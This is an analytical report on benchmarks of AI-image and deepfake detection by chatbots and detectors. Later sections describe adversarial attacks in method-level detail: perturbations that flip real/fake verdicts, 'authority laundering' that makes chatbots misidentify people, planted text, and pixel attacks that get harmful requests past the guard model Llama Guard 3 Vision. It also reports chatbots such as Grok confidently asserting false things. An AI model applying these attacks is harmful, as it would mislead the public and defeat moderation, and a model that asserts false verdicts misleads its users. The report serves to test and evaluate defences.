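Many fakes that matter are pictures of text, such as a news page that never existed or an official letter nobody sent. For *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 real screenshots and photographed documents in 28 languages and compared them with 10,000 generated ones. They removed the metadata and compressed all the images in the same way, so that models couldn't use those differences to tell real from fake. They prompted each VLM to look for signs such as badly formed letters and layouts that don't match the real platform.

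None of the 14 specialised detectors or three VLMs reached 80% accuracy. The VLMs were heavily biased towards labelling images as real. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 97.4% of the real images but detected only 37.8% of the fakes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 50.9% and Gemini 3 Pro detected 55.1%.

The text seems to be what makes these fakes hard to detect. The researchers also used one generator, GPT-Image-2, to make fakes of ordinary scenes without any writing. GPT-5.4 detected 93.3% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 87.3% and Gemini 3 Pro detected 73.3%. GPT-5.4's accuracy on holiday snapshots would therefore be almost no guide to how well it detects a forged bank letter. Newer generators also render text better. GPT-Image-2 readably reproduced 70.0% of the names and numbers in its prompts, while Qwen-Image-2 reproduced 41.8%, and all three VLMs were much more accurate on Qwen-Image-2's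 pictures.

Accuracy varied widely by language, as this selection shows.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 93.9% | 89.8% | 84.2% |
| Marathi | 85.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Italian | 88.5% | 92.7% | 81.0% |
| English | 65.6% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Chinese | 56.4% | 66.1% | 76.3% |
| Arabic | 53.5% | 58.1% | 72.0% |
| Portuguese | 46.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
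| Thai | 61.3% | 50.0% | 54.6% |

VLMs do better in Amharic and Marathi than in most other languages, despite having had little training material in them, while English ranks in the middle. This is probably because image generators also had little training material in those scripts, and so leave malformed letters that a VLM can spot. *TextFake* similarly suggests that generators learned from so much English text that their output looks right. If so, the advantage in Amharic will shrink as generators improve. Thai, which was hard for all three VLMs, doesn't fit this explanation well.

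The exact ranking of languages may be unreliable because the paper doesn't give separate scores for real and fake images in each language, and a model that tends to answer "real" will score well wherever most of the images are real. Some figures also can't come from the full set. GPT-5.4's 93.9% on Amharic doesn't match any whole number out of the collection's 483 Amharic images, so the model may have judged only some of them. Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy of 77.9% is too high for its scores on real and fake images, which would average about 74% on an even split.

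### Edited photographs, and a comparison with purpose-built detectors

To check whether a picture is real, an organisation can pay a commercial detection service, run a free detector on its own computers, or ask a general VLM. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on 100 images chosen for difficulty. The 79 fakes included face swaps, stills from generated videos and real photographs partly altered with a phone's AI editor. Most of the images were small and heavily compressed, like pictures that have passed through several apps.

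With so many fakes in the set, a program that always answered "fake" would be 79% accurate. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is high only if a system does well on both real and fake images:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

TP and TN are the numbers of fake and real images that the system judged correctly. FP is the number of false positives, real images it judged fake, and FN is the number of false negatives, fakes it judged real. A perfect system scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

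| System | Type | Fakes caught | Real images passed | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fake" | (for comparison) | 100% | 0% | 79% | 0 |
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 85.7% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 90.5% | 85% | 0.65 |
| Gemini | VLM | 51.9% | 95.2% | 61% | 0.39 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 100% | 49% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VLM | 35.4% | 100% | 49% | 0.32 |
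| DRCT | Open-source | 35.4% | 90.5% | 47% | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.2 | VLM | 89.9% | 0% | 71% | −0.15 |

Two commercial services clearly outperformed Gemini, which beat the other three. The median MCC was 0.32 for the five commercial services, 0.20 for the seven VLMs and 0.06 for the 24 open-source detectors. Accuracy can mislead. For example, GLM-5.2, a VLM from the Chinese company Zhipu, classified 71% of the images correctly, more than Gemini, but it labelled every real photograph as fake.

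Some of the weaker results come from where a system sets its threshold for calling an image fake. TruthScan gave a random fake a higher score than a random real image 92% of the time, but most of its scores for fakes fell below the 0.5 needed for a "fake" verdict. DRCT, a free detector, scored 87% on the same measure, better than any of the VLMs. An operator could lower the threshold for either system, as long as they used one set of labelled images to choose the new threshold and another to test it.

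The sample is too small to show which product is best. Each system judged the images only once, and with 21 real images, one mistake changes the false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. Even a system that judged all 21 correctly could have an actual false-alarm rate of 13%, by the calculation used earlier for a test without failures. The paper also lists some VLMs only by family name, such as "Gemini", which makes it hard for a buyer to know which version would give the same result.

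Deshmukh and colleagues describe phone edits as the hardest group, because most of the picture is authentic and a judgement of the whole image tends towards "real". Most of the doctored photograph of Elon Musk at the White House state dinner was also authentic. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called it authentic and defended details including the utensils in Musk's hand. The false part was plausible too, because footage of Musk doing something similar with cutlery had gone viral the year before, as Novak recalls.

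### Chatbots as people use them

Chatbot users typically upload something and ask whether it is real, and rarely provide labelled examples or a list of features to inspect. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this situation in January for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible Sora logo. They then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, which gave 40 tests per chatbot. Grok failed to identify the video as generated in 95% of its tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%.

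With the logo still visible, the failure rates fell to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. The chatbots were evidently much better at reading a label than at recognising a generated video without one. Grok attributed one video with the logo to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist.

Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to answer as a failure because it didn't tell the user the video was fake. For someone deciding whether to share a video, "I can't tell" is much less harmful than "yes, it's real", so the published failure rates overstate how often the chatbots misled anyone. The test also included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. OpenAI replied to NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is ...", but ChatGPT mentioned this limitation to users in only 2.5% of the tests.

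Chatbots can also mistake real photographs for generated ones. In a 2025 test described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed seven chatbots ten genuine press photographs. Every chatbot called at least one AI-generated, and one version of ChatGPT did so for six. When asked where the pictures came from, the chatbots gave the correct place, date and photographer in only 14 of 280 queries. Sometimes a chatbot called a downloaded photograph generated but a screenshot of the same picture real, or the reverse.

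Web search explains some of these errors. A reverse image search compares the picture itself with a database, but most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and searched for that description, which can fit many pictures. One chatbot mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one that had been shelled in Ukraine. Grok said a photograph of floods in Valencia was taken in Venice because it gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach". GPT-5 said a Reuters photograph from Gaza was generated because it hadn't found the picture in the news, although the news had carried it. Even a perfect search won't find a photograph that a witness took ten minutes ago, so a chatbot that reasons this way will call it fake.

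Search helps most once someone else has checked the image. In Full Fact's trial, all the chatbots that had called the fake Ryanair picture real corrected their answers after the charity published its article. With a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers based on the fact-check, but two other Gemini models still called the picture real.

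Google said it tested the same claims on the Gemini website and the answers "consistently debunked" them. But it ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's articles were already online, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day. Both companies made a fairer objection, which is that Full Fact reached the models through a developer connection and not through the apps that most people use. An app may add instructions or searches. Full Fact's count of errors can't be turned into an error rate, because the charity doesn't say how many answers it collected, and some of the errors had nothing to do with images.

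### Prompts, versions and the newest models

Claude Opus 4.8 appears in two of these tests with opposite results. In the portrait study, it called 68% of the real photographs fake. In VendorBench-100, it called no real photographs fake but missed 65% of the generated or altered pictures. The portrait researchers gave it labelled examples and clear images of faces, while Deshmukh and colleagues gave it no examples and mostly small, compressed pictures. Either difference could explain the results, since nobody varied them separately. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's tendency to call pictures real or fake in a published benchmark will be the same on other pictures with another prompt.

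The choice of practice images alone can change accuracy a lot. Across passes with different practice images, GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy on the portraits ranged from 64.0% to 82.2%, and even GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5% once. Some of this is the chance variation that hosted models show anyway. Telling a model to answer like a person in their twenties or sixties had little effect, at most 3.8 points in a small trial with four models. More computation also had little effect. With its reasoning effort at the maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 92.8% to 94.3%, or one more correct answer in each of the three groups of images.

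Newer and more expensive models are not always better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 22.7 points lower on the portraits than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company. Kimi K3, a July release with a strong reputation for programming, came twelfth of 19.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are the newest models in any of these tests, and their makers have since released others. Both were scored on portraits from generators that were already a year old. The hardest fakes to detect, from Gemini 3 and GPT-Image-2, were used to test older VLMs. The best published result therefore comes from a new model tested on old fakes, while a platform has to deal with whatever generators people are using now. An operator who wants to know how well a current model detects current fakes will have to generate some and test the model on them.

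## Testing whether small changes reverse a verdict of real or fake

Small, deliberate changes to an image can reverse a VLM's verdict of real or fake. In published tests, the success rate ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the model, the images and the verdict the attacker wanted. Vice and colleagues tested five open models in July 2025 by altering the fine texture of photographs and generated images. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues got commercial models to call famous news photographs fake. Neither group reports testing random noise of the same size on the same images, so their results don't show how much the reversals depend on choosing the changes carefully.

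### Searching for changes that move a rating

Vice and colleagues asked each model to rate an image's realism from 0 (certainly not real) to 10 (certainly real), and counted any rating above 5 as a verdict of "real". They then looked for small changes that would raise the ratings of generated images and lower those of photographs. Each altered image *I*′ follows the formula

*I*′ = *F*⁻¹( *F*(*I*) + Δ )

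where *I* is the original. The Fourier transform, *F*, rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The attack adds a change, Δ, to some of the finest patterns only, and the reverse transform, *F*⁻¹, turns the result back into pixels.

A program finds Δ by trial and error. It generates a batch of random candidates, has the model rate the image with each one added, and keeps the candidate that brings the rating closest to a target on the other side of the scale. In simplified form, with *R* for the model's rating:

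Δ kept = the candidate for which | *R*(*I*′) − target | is smallest

The next round starts from the image as altered so far. The program stops when the rating reaches the target, or after 100 candidates at most.

The main test used Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images called real | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| Photographs called real | 90.8% | 86.6% |
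| Balanced accuracy | 54.0% | 49.9% |

The last row follows from the other two. Qwen2-VL-7B was barely better than guessing on unaltered images and no better than guessing on altered ones. Someone who wanted to pass off a generated picture as real would usually not have needed to alter it, because the model judged five out of six unaltered generated pictures to be real.

The model correctly rated 17.2% of the generated images as not real before the attack and 13.2% after it. This drop is only four percentage points, but it means at least 23% of the model's correct verdicts on fakes became wrong. By the same calculation, at least 4.6% of its correct verdicts on photographs became wrong.

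### Large differences between image sets and models

The overall figures combine ten sets of images with very different results. This selection shows the percentage of images that four of the models classified as real, before and after the changes. Stable Diffusion is a family of image generators, and ImageNet, Flickr30k and CIFAR-10 are standard research collections of photographs.

| Image set | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | BLIP-2, smaller | BLIP-2, larger |
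|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated: fantasy scenes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 | 1.3 → 2.7 | 93.4 → 96.3 | 80.1 → 88.6 |
| Generated: outdoor scenes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 95.9 → 99.2 | 60.3 → 73.6 | 91.6 → 92.6 | 85.4 → 91.0 |
| Generated: ImageNet subjects, older Stable Diffusion | 86.5 → 91.7 | 79.8 → 83.8 | 100 → 100 | 70.0 → 76.0 |
| Photographs: ImageNet | 89.9 → 88.9 | 93.9 → 91.8 | 98.0 → 94.9 | 71.1 → 30.9 |
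| Photographs: Flickr30k | 92.3 → 91.8 | 95.0 → 94.0 | 99.0 → 91.0 | 78.0 → 23.0 |
| Photographs: CIFAR-10 | 89.0 → 71.5 | 15.0 → 10.0 | 74.0 → 70.0 | 39.0 → 39.0 |

This attack reduced the share of real photographs that Qwen2-VL-7B called real by 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.5 to 1.8 points on each of the other four collections. CIFAR-10 accounts for over four-fifths of the fall in a simple average of the five. Its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so even their finest patterns are coarse compared with the subject. A newsroom or platform that receives full-sized photographs should expect a fall closer to one point from this attack on this model.

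The larger BLIP-2 model did much worse. The changes cut the share of photographs it called real from 78% to 23% on Flickr30k and from 77% to 58% on COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. They also had a large effect on its ImageNet results. Judging by the published percentages, this model was probably tested on only about 100 images per collection, but a fall of 55 points is far too large to be sampling error.

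Vice and colleagues suspect that larger models' verdicts are easier to change because these models have richer internal representations. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2-VL-7B is slightly larger than this BLIP-2 model and its verdicts on the same photographs hardly changed. Vice and colleagues also describe the larger BLIP-2 as confused because its average ratings are near the middle of the scale, but few of its individual ratings are. On Flickr30k, it rated 78% of the untouched photographs above 6 and the other 22% below 4. After the changes, it rated 22% above 6 and 77% below 4. The attack made ratings jump from one end of the scale to the other, which looks more like the model switching between a few stock answers than gradually becoming less certain.

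The fifth model, Qwen2-VL-2B, shows the opposite pattern. Its average rating of ImageNet photographs fell by 0.6 points, but it classified 99% of them as real both before and after. A change in the average rating matters to a user only if it moves images across the threshold.

### What the ratings depend on

Vice and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL-7B are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that low-level image statistics influence these verdicts more than the content of the picture does. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made both the fantasy scenes and the outdoor scenes, but Qwen called 14.5% of the fantasy scenes real and 95.9% of the outdoor scenes, a gap of 81 points. The perturbations moved those shares by 6.0 and 3.3 points. Fantasy scenes may also differ from outdoor scenes in texture, but the obvious explanation for the gap is that their subjects, such as a sword in an enchanted mist, don't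 look like something a camera recorded.

The gap also raises doubts about what the model was rating. "How real is this?" can mean "did a camera take this?" or "could this exist?" A model that answers the second question will flag a picture of a dragon but miss a generated picture of a traffic jam. Anyone testing whether a model can judge authenticity should include generated pictures of ordinary scenes and score them separately.

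The study's closest thing to a control is a set of mid-frequency changes, which the researchers had selected for their effect on captions rather than on ratings. These changes raised the average rating of generated images by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.28 for the high-frequency changes. The contrast is weaker for photographs, where the mid-frequency changes lowered the average rating by 0.37 points and the high-frequency changes by 0.62. Although the mid-frequency changes lowered the average rating of photographs, the share called real rose slightly, from 90.8% to 93.5%.

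So the high-frequency attack probably affects generated images in a specific way, while much of the drop for photographs might come from changing the picture at all. The comparison can't settle either point, because the two kinds of change differ both in frequency and in the effect the program selected them for. Separating these two factors would require testing high-frequency noise that wasn't selected for its effect, and Vice and colleagues report no such test.

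Selection creates a further problem if a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model rates a generated image as real on 2% of queries, whatever noise the image contains. A program that tries 100 candidates and stops at the first "real" will succeed with probability

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

even though none of its changes had any effect. To rule this out, the tester can query the finished image again several times and count only those answers, and send the untouched image as many times as there were candidates.

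An attacker who gets a fake labelled "real" within 100 attempts can post a screenshot of the answer, whether it came from luck or a weakness in the model. The control still matters for testing the claim that these models use fine texture as a sign of authenticity, and for judging whether blurring that texture could fix the problem.

Vice and colleagues show enlarged crops to argue that their changes to images are invisible, but they do not report testing whether viewers could see them. They left out GPT, Claude and Gemini because usage limits and fees made extensive testing impractical.

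### Making news photographs look fabricated

Zhang and colleagues did test commercial models, but with a different method and aim. They call their attack "AI authority laundering". The attacker wants people to believe something false and alters a photograph so that a trusted chatbot will assert it. The attack works only if the model's answer serves the attacker's purpose and a person reading the exchange sees an ordinary picture with an ordinary question beside it.

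The attacker always chooses the image and sometimes writes the question. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust that an attacker can exploit. People believe a chatbot's answers, and when a model doesn't refuse to process an image, platforms treat that as a sign that the image is acceptable. Verdicts of real or fake involve the first kind of trust.

For the main authenticity test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the arrival of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. CLIP-style encoders match pictures with words, so an attacker can alter a picture to make it match a chosen phrase more closely. The researchers changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps, until public encoders produced numbers for the photograph similar to those for the words "fake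 news". They then asked six models, five times each, whether the photograph was authentic.

| Model | Answers of "fake", out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 37.5% |

The accompanying text says that every model except Claude Opus 4.6 was fooled in most cases, but Qwen's figure is 47.5%. Both could be true if "cases" means photographs, since Qwen might have answered "fake" at least three times out of five for five of the eight photographs and rarely for the rest. Without results for each photograph, a reader should go by the percentages.

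Every model wrongly answered "fake" at least once in five attempts for seven of the eight photographs. Claude Opus 4.6's 15 wrong answers were therefore spread over at least seven photographs, averaging about two in five attempts on each. Two people who ask it about the same altered picture could easily get opposite answers, and the one who got "fake" could post that answer.

Each model's forty answers come from only eight pictures, so they are weaker evidence than answers about forty different pictures would be. By the calculation used earlier for tests without failures, a model that fails on all eight could have a true failure rate as low as 69% on photographs of this kind. The four-answer gap between Qwen and Claude does not justify choosing one over the other. The 100% result is for a Gemini model built to generate and edit images, not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general model that the researchers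 used in other tests.

Zhang and colleagues give no results for the same eight photographs without changes. The Tow Center's test showed that chatbots sometimes call genuine press photographs AI-generated. Such mistakes are probably rare with pictures this famous, so they are unlikely to explain a rate of 97.5%, though they could explain more of a rate of 37.5%.

The lack of a random-noise test is a bigger gap, because the models may be answering "fake" in response to the noise itself. ChatGPT said the altered moon landing photograph "appears altered / synthetic", which was correct. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed models an image of a woman beside its perturbed copy and asked which one had been manipulated. All the models picked the right one, citing visible noise. A model might therefore call the historical photographs fake because it detects tampering, rather than because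 the numbers representing the moon have been replaced by those for "fake news". Testing random noise of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

Either way, the answer "fake" misleads a user who asked whether the event happened, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models are reacting to traces of tampering, a developer could have them answer separately whether someone has changed the file and whether the event took place. Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the answers, and it may also have confused these two questions by counting "this image looks altered" as a denial of the event.

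A verdict of "fake" may also have little to do with the facts, even with newer models and no perturbation. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested 36 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on authentic and forged versions of well-known images, and checked whether models that correctly answered "fake" also gave the relevant fact. With the default question, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did both for 46.6% of the forgeries. Asking the models to verify the image produced more correct verdicts, but for most models, the number of "fake" answers grew faster than the number with a sound reason. Part of the apparent detection therefore comes from models being more inclined to answer "fake" when asked to verify an image.

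All eight historical photographs were real, so the test covers only false positives. It doesn't show whether the same technique could make a generated picture pass as genuine.

### Putting the wrong name to a face

An authentic photograph can still mislead if the model names the wrong person in it. Zhang and colleagues used one picture of each of ten public figures, including Elon Musk, Beyoncé, Donald Trump and Shah Rukh Khan, and altered each picture nine times, once towards each of the other nine people. They asked four models to name the person in each of the 90 altered images. They excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 because those models decline to identify people.

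| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

The middle column is the stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to identify Beyoncé as "Elon Musk" by accident or because of random noise. The right-hand column is harder to interpret, because the researchers don't report how often the models named these ten people correctly in unaltered pictures. Some of the 84% to 96% may be cases where the model wouldn't have named the person anyway.

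Switching someone's identity was easier between people of the same gender, and men were easier targets than women. Attempts involving Black celebrities succeeded at most 29% of the time, compared with 62% each for attempts among white celebrities and among South Asian celebrities. Each ethnic group included only two or three people, so the difference could easily come from pose, lighting or the particular photographs. Zhang and colleagues treat the finding as preliminary.

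News stories show the consequences most clearly. The researchers altered a screenshot of an article about a drug-dealing arrest, and Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk as its subject in all five attempts, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to answer. They then altered a *New York Times* report of the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, whose name was in the headline. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both named Musk in every attempt, as did every other model except Llama 4 Maverick. A model that refuses to identify people in one context may therefore identify them in another.

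Searching the web may not help, because the perturbation can mislead the search engine too. When the researchers submitted a perturbed picture of Trump to Google's reverse image search, it returned results about Musk. Google, Bing and Yandex returned only generic results for a perturbed picture of the serial killer Ted Bundy. A screenshot of a perturbed image produced the same kind of error, so the effect can survive ordinary sharing.

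### Where the attack weakens

The attack gets much weaker when the changes are smaller. With a pixel budget of 4 steps instead of 8, the models almost never gave the attacker's chosen name, though in one shopping test 4 steps were enough to turn most models against an Apple Watch. A budget of 16 steps worked considerably better than 8. Fooling several unfamiliar models at once seems to require fairly strong patterns, which are easier to see. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their images contain visible traces, especially at high resolution, and that attentive users could spot some of them. They did nothing to hide the traces beyond keeping to the pixel budget, so a more careful attacker could probably hide them better.

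Text in an image also makes these attacks harder, because the models read it. When the researchers altered only the photograph inside a news screenshot, the attack failed on every model. They had to alter the whole screenshot, and even then the model gave the correct headline and person when asked what the article said. Pictures of medicine boxes needed an attack budget four times as large. Users can therefore ask the model to quote the writing in an image, or to describe the image in detail before judging it. Such questions are more likely to expose a mismatch than "who is this?" or "is this real?". In one example, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes, but its answer revealed the manipulation by mentioning Air Jordans.

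The researchers chose their images by hand, picking originals and targets that seemed likely to work. They say they didn't cherry-pick the examples, and the identity test supports this claim because it used every possible pairing of the ten people. But results from hand-picked images don't measure how often the attack could produce a false verdict on an arbitrary photograph.

Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower limits for a determined attacker, who could test many versions of a picture through a private account and publish only one that worked. That argument is sound for anyone who needs a single viral post, and the wrong answers occurred on seven of the eight photographs, which suggests that few attempts would be needed. This is not evidence of how many people are actually doing it, and the researchers write that such attacks on the public might start to appear.

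They reported their findings to xAI, Grok's developer, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. xAI had not responded by the time the paper came out.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer releases have replaced the models in both studies, and nobody appears to have repeated either test on the replacements. But two papers from autumn 2026 show that perturbations made without access to a commercial model could still change what it recognised. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), published in September, reports perturbations that mislead 24 models, ten of them leading commercial ones, more often than earlier methods did. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), published in October, tested altered pictures on versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages. All three described a pizza as elephants and a dog as a set of tools.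 This handful of examples can't give a failure rate, and mistaking a pizza for an elephant is a different error from calling a photograph fake.

The closest recent test of authenticity verdicts is *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), which added short visible text or a logo to 2,500 images, half of them real, and asked vision-language models whether each image was real or fake. Some additions pointed towards the wrong answer, for example by labelling a real photograph as fake. Others were unrelated words, such as "piano basket", used as a control. The table gives the flip rates, and for misleading additions it shows the range across four kinds.

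| Model and error | Unrelated words | Misleading text or logo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 calls a real image fake | 6.7% | 32.5% to 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 calls a fake image real | 3.9% | 17.4% to 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 calls a real image fake | 8.9% | 30.8% to 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 calls a fake image real | 6.9% | 13.8% to 40.2% |

The control makes these results easier to interpret than those of the two perturbation studies. Unrelated words flipped fewer than one verdict in ten, so most of the effect on these two models comes from what the text means. Ivy-xDetector, a VLM trained specifically to spot generated images, was an exception. Unrelated words alone turned 21.5% of its correct "fake" verdicts into "real", and a misleading label turned 34.1%. Without the control, a reader would have attributed the whole 34.1% to the label.

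Added text changed both commercial models' verdicts from real to fake more easily than from fake to real. The most damaging addition to real photographs was a line that looked like a file path and implied that the image was generated. The equivalent line claiming authenticity was far less effective, and in one example the model's response rejected it as misleading. However, GPT-5.4 had few correct verdicts on fakes to reverse, because it caught 48.7% of them without added text. The strongest attack would reduce that to about 21%.

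Lee and colleagues compared three models with and without a reasoning mode, and misleading additions succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. The models sometimes listed the planted text among their reasons for the verdict. In a smaller test of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, the largest recognised 88% of untouched fakes, compared with 50% for the smallest. But a planted instruction misled the largest more often, both into calling fakes real and into calling real images fake. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that is accurate on unaltered images will resist these attacks.

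On images that Ivy-xDetector had misjudged, an instruction naming the right answer corrected 74% of the verdicts, compared with 38% for unrelated words. The model was following the text, whether or not it was true.

A hidden perturbation may work partly like a visible added label, by putting words into the image. When Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette and legible fragments of the words. A photograph adjusted to match "fake news" might also carry faint traces of that phrase, which the model then reads. Neither group tested this. A tester could adjust the same photographs to match a neutral phrase of similar length, with the same limit on pixel changes, and count how often the verdict is still "fake".

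## Testing content review for missed harm and false alarms

A wrong authenticity verdict misleads whoever reads it, but an error in content review can also lead a platform to delete a picture or penalise an account before a person has reviewed the case. In published tests, small pixel changes have caused openly available guard models to pass harmful requests as safe and to label ordinary photographs as violent or sexual.

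### From an image to an action

Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision to screen conversations with chatbots. As Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe it, the model receives a numbered list of prohibited categories, a conversation that includes an image, and an instruction to judge either the user's request or the chatbot's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories that apply. The standard list has 13, from violent crimes to false information about how elections work. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, write the process as

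*G*( *I*, *T* ) = ( *y*, *c* )

where *G* is the guard model, *I* is the image, *T* is the accompanying text, *y* is the label and *c* is the category.

Many newer guard models take their rules from the operator at the time of use. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes one of them, notes that such a model may label a harmful picture safe if no current rule covers it. A "safe" label therefore means only that the model found no breach of the rules it was given.

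Some guards can also give reasons for their labels. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model with a fast mode that returns only a label, plus categories if the operator wants them. This takes about 76 milliseconds for an image with text when the model handles one request at a time. A slower mode writes out its reasoning before giving the label. Nvidia recommends the fast mode for front-line filtering and the slower one for audits. The reasoning doesn't reliably make the label more accurate. It raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83 under custom rules for a games scenario, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under custom rules for film.

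The platform's own software then turns the label, category or score into an action. These are common options:

| Action | What might trigger it | If the guard model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the image | A score above a high threshold | A harmless post or request fails |
| Limit its reach | A middling score | Fewer people see the post, and its owner may not know why |
| Suspend the account | A severe category, or several violations | The user loses access to everything on the account |
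| Send it to a person | A score near the threshold | A reviewer can correct the mistake, after a delay |

The category can matter as much as the label, because a platform might hide a picture for nudity but suspend an account immediately for child sexual exploitation. Where the guard gives a score, Mistral AI notes that operators can also rank items by it, so reviewers could start with the most suspicious ones.

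When a model labels an image safe, the image is usually posted without further review. Reviewers who see only flagged images can therefore correct false alarms but will never find the harmful images the model missed. To estimate how much harmful material gets through, a platform also needs people to check a random sample of the images the model passed.

### The 2024 test of missed harm

Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on 100 harmful conversations in which the user's request included an image. They had white-box access to the model and altered only the images, to make the model more likely to answer "safe". The table shows how many of these conversations the model labelled safe.

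| What the model judged | Unaltered image | Budget of 8 steps | 128 steps | 255 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 21% | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| The chatbot's reply | 6% | 22% | 27% | 27% |

The widely quoted rise in the miss rate from 21% to 70% is for requests at the smallest attack budget. The model caught 79 of the 100 requests before the attack and 30 after it, so at least 62% of its correct labels became wrong. Chi and colleagues do not report a test with random noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a rise of 49 points.

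With a budget of 255 steps, an attacker can replace the picture with any other. The model still caught 18% of the requests, probably because the words alone were harmful enough. A photograph posted without a caption has no words to judge, so an attack on image-only uploads might succeed more often, though this test can't show whether it would. The model judges requests that combine pictures and words, with or without the reply, and Chi and colleagues say it isn't meant to be used as an image safety classifier.

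The check on replies held up better because most of the evidence is in the reply's text, which the altered image doesn't change. Chi and colleagues advise operators to check both the request and the reply. A chatbot operator can do this, but a social network reviewing photographs has no reply to check, so it can't use the more reliable method.

The 100 conversations also seem to have been easier than usual. On Meta's full internal test set, with no attack, the model missed about 38% of harmful requests, compared with 21% in these conversations. Performance also varied by category, which an average doesn't show. When the model judged replies, its F1 score was 0.995 for weapons of mass destruction but 0.70 for child sexual exploitation, the lowest of the 13 categories.

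Chi and colleagues consider their results a reasonable upper bound on the model's weakness in practice, because a real attacker would often know less. For example, an attacker might not see the chatbot's reply, which the researchers used to design the attack. But they tried only one established method of altering images, and a better method could succeed more often. The model was also vulnerable in a separate test on text-only conversations, where adding a string of characters to the request raised the share of harmful requests labelled safe from 4% to 72%.

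### What later guard models report

These figures are for a model that is now two years old. Developers have published many accuracy scores for its successors, but the main documents for four of those models contain no comparable figure for perturbed images.

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the information page for the 2025 successor, warns that adversarial attacks may bypass the model but gives no success rate for them. It reports that in ordinary use, Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of the harmful replies in conversations with a single image and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones.

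Meta says the newer model's 41% is ten points better than Llama Guard 3 Vision's score on the same test, which puts the older model at about 31%. But Chi and colleagues reported that the older model caught 92% of harmful replies. Both figures come from Meta's own test sets. The newer test gives each category equal weight, but this can't explain much of the gap, since the older model did reasonably well in every category. The newer test must contain much harder cases or apply the rules differently. A buyer who compared the older model's 92% with the newer model's 41% would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

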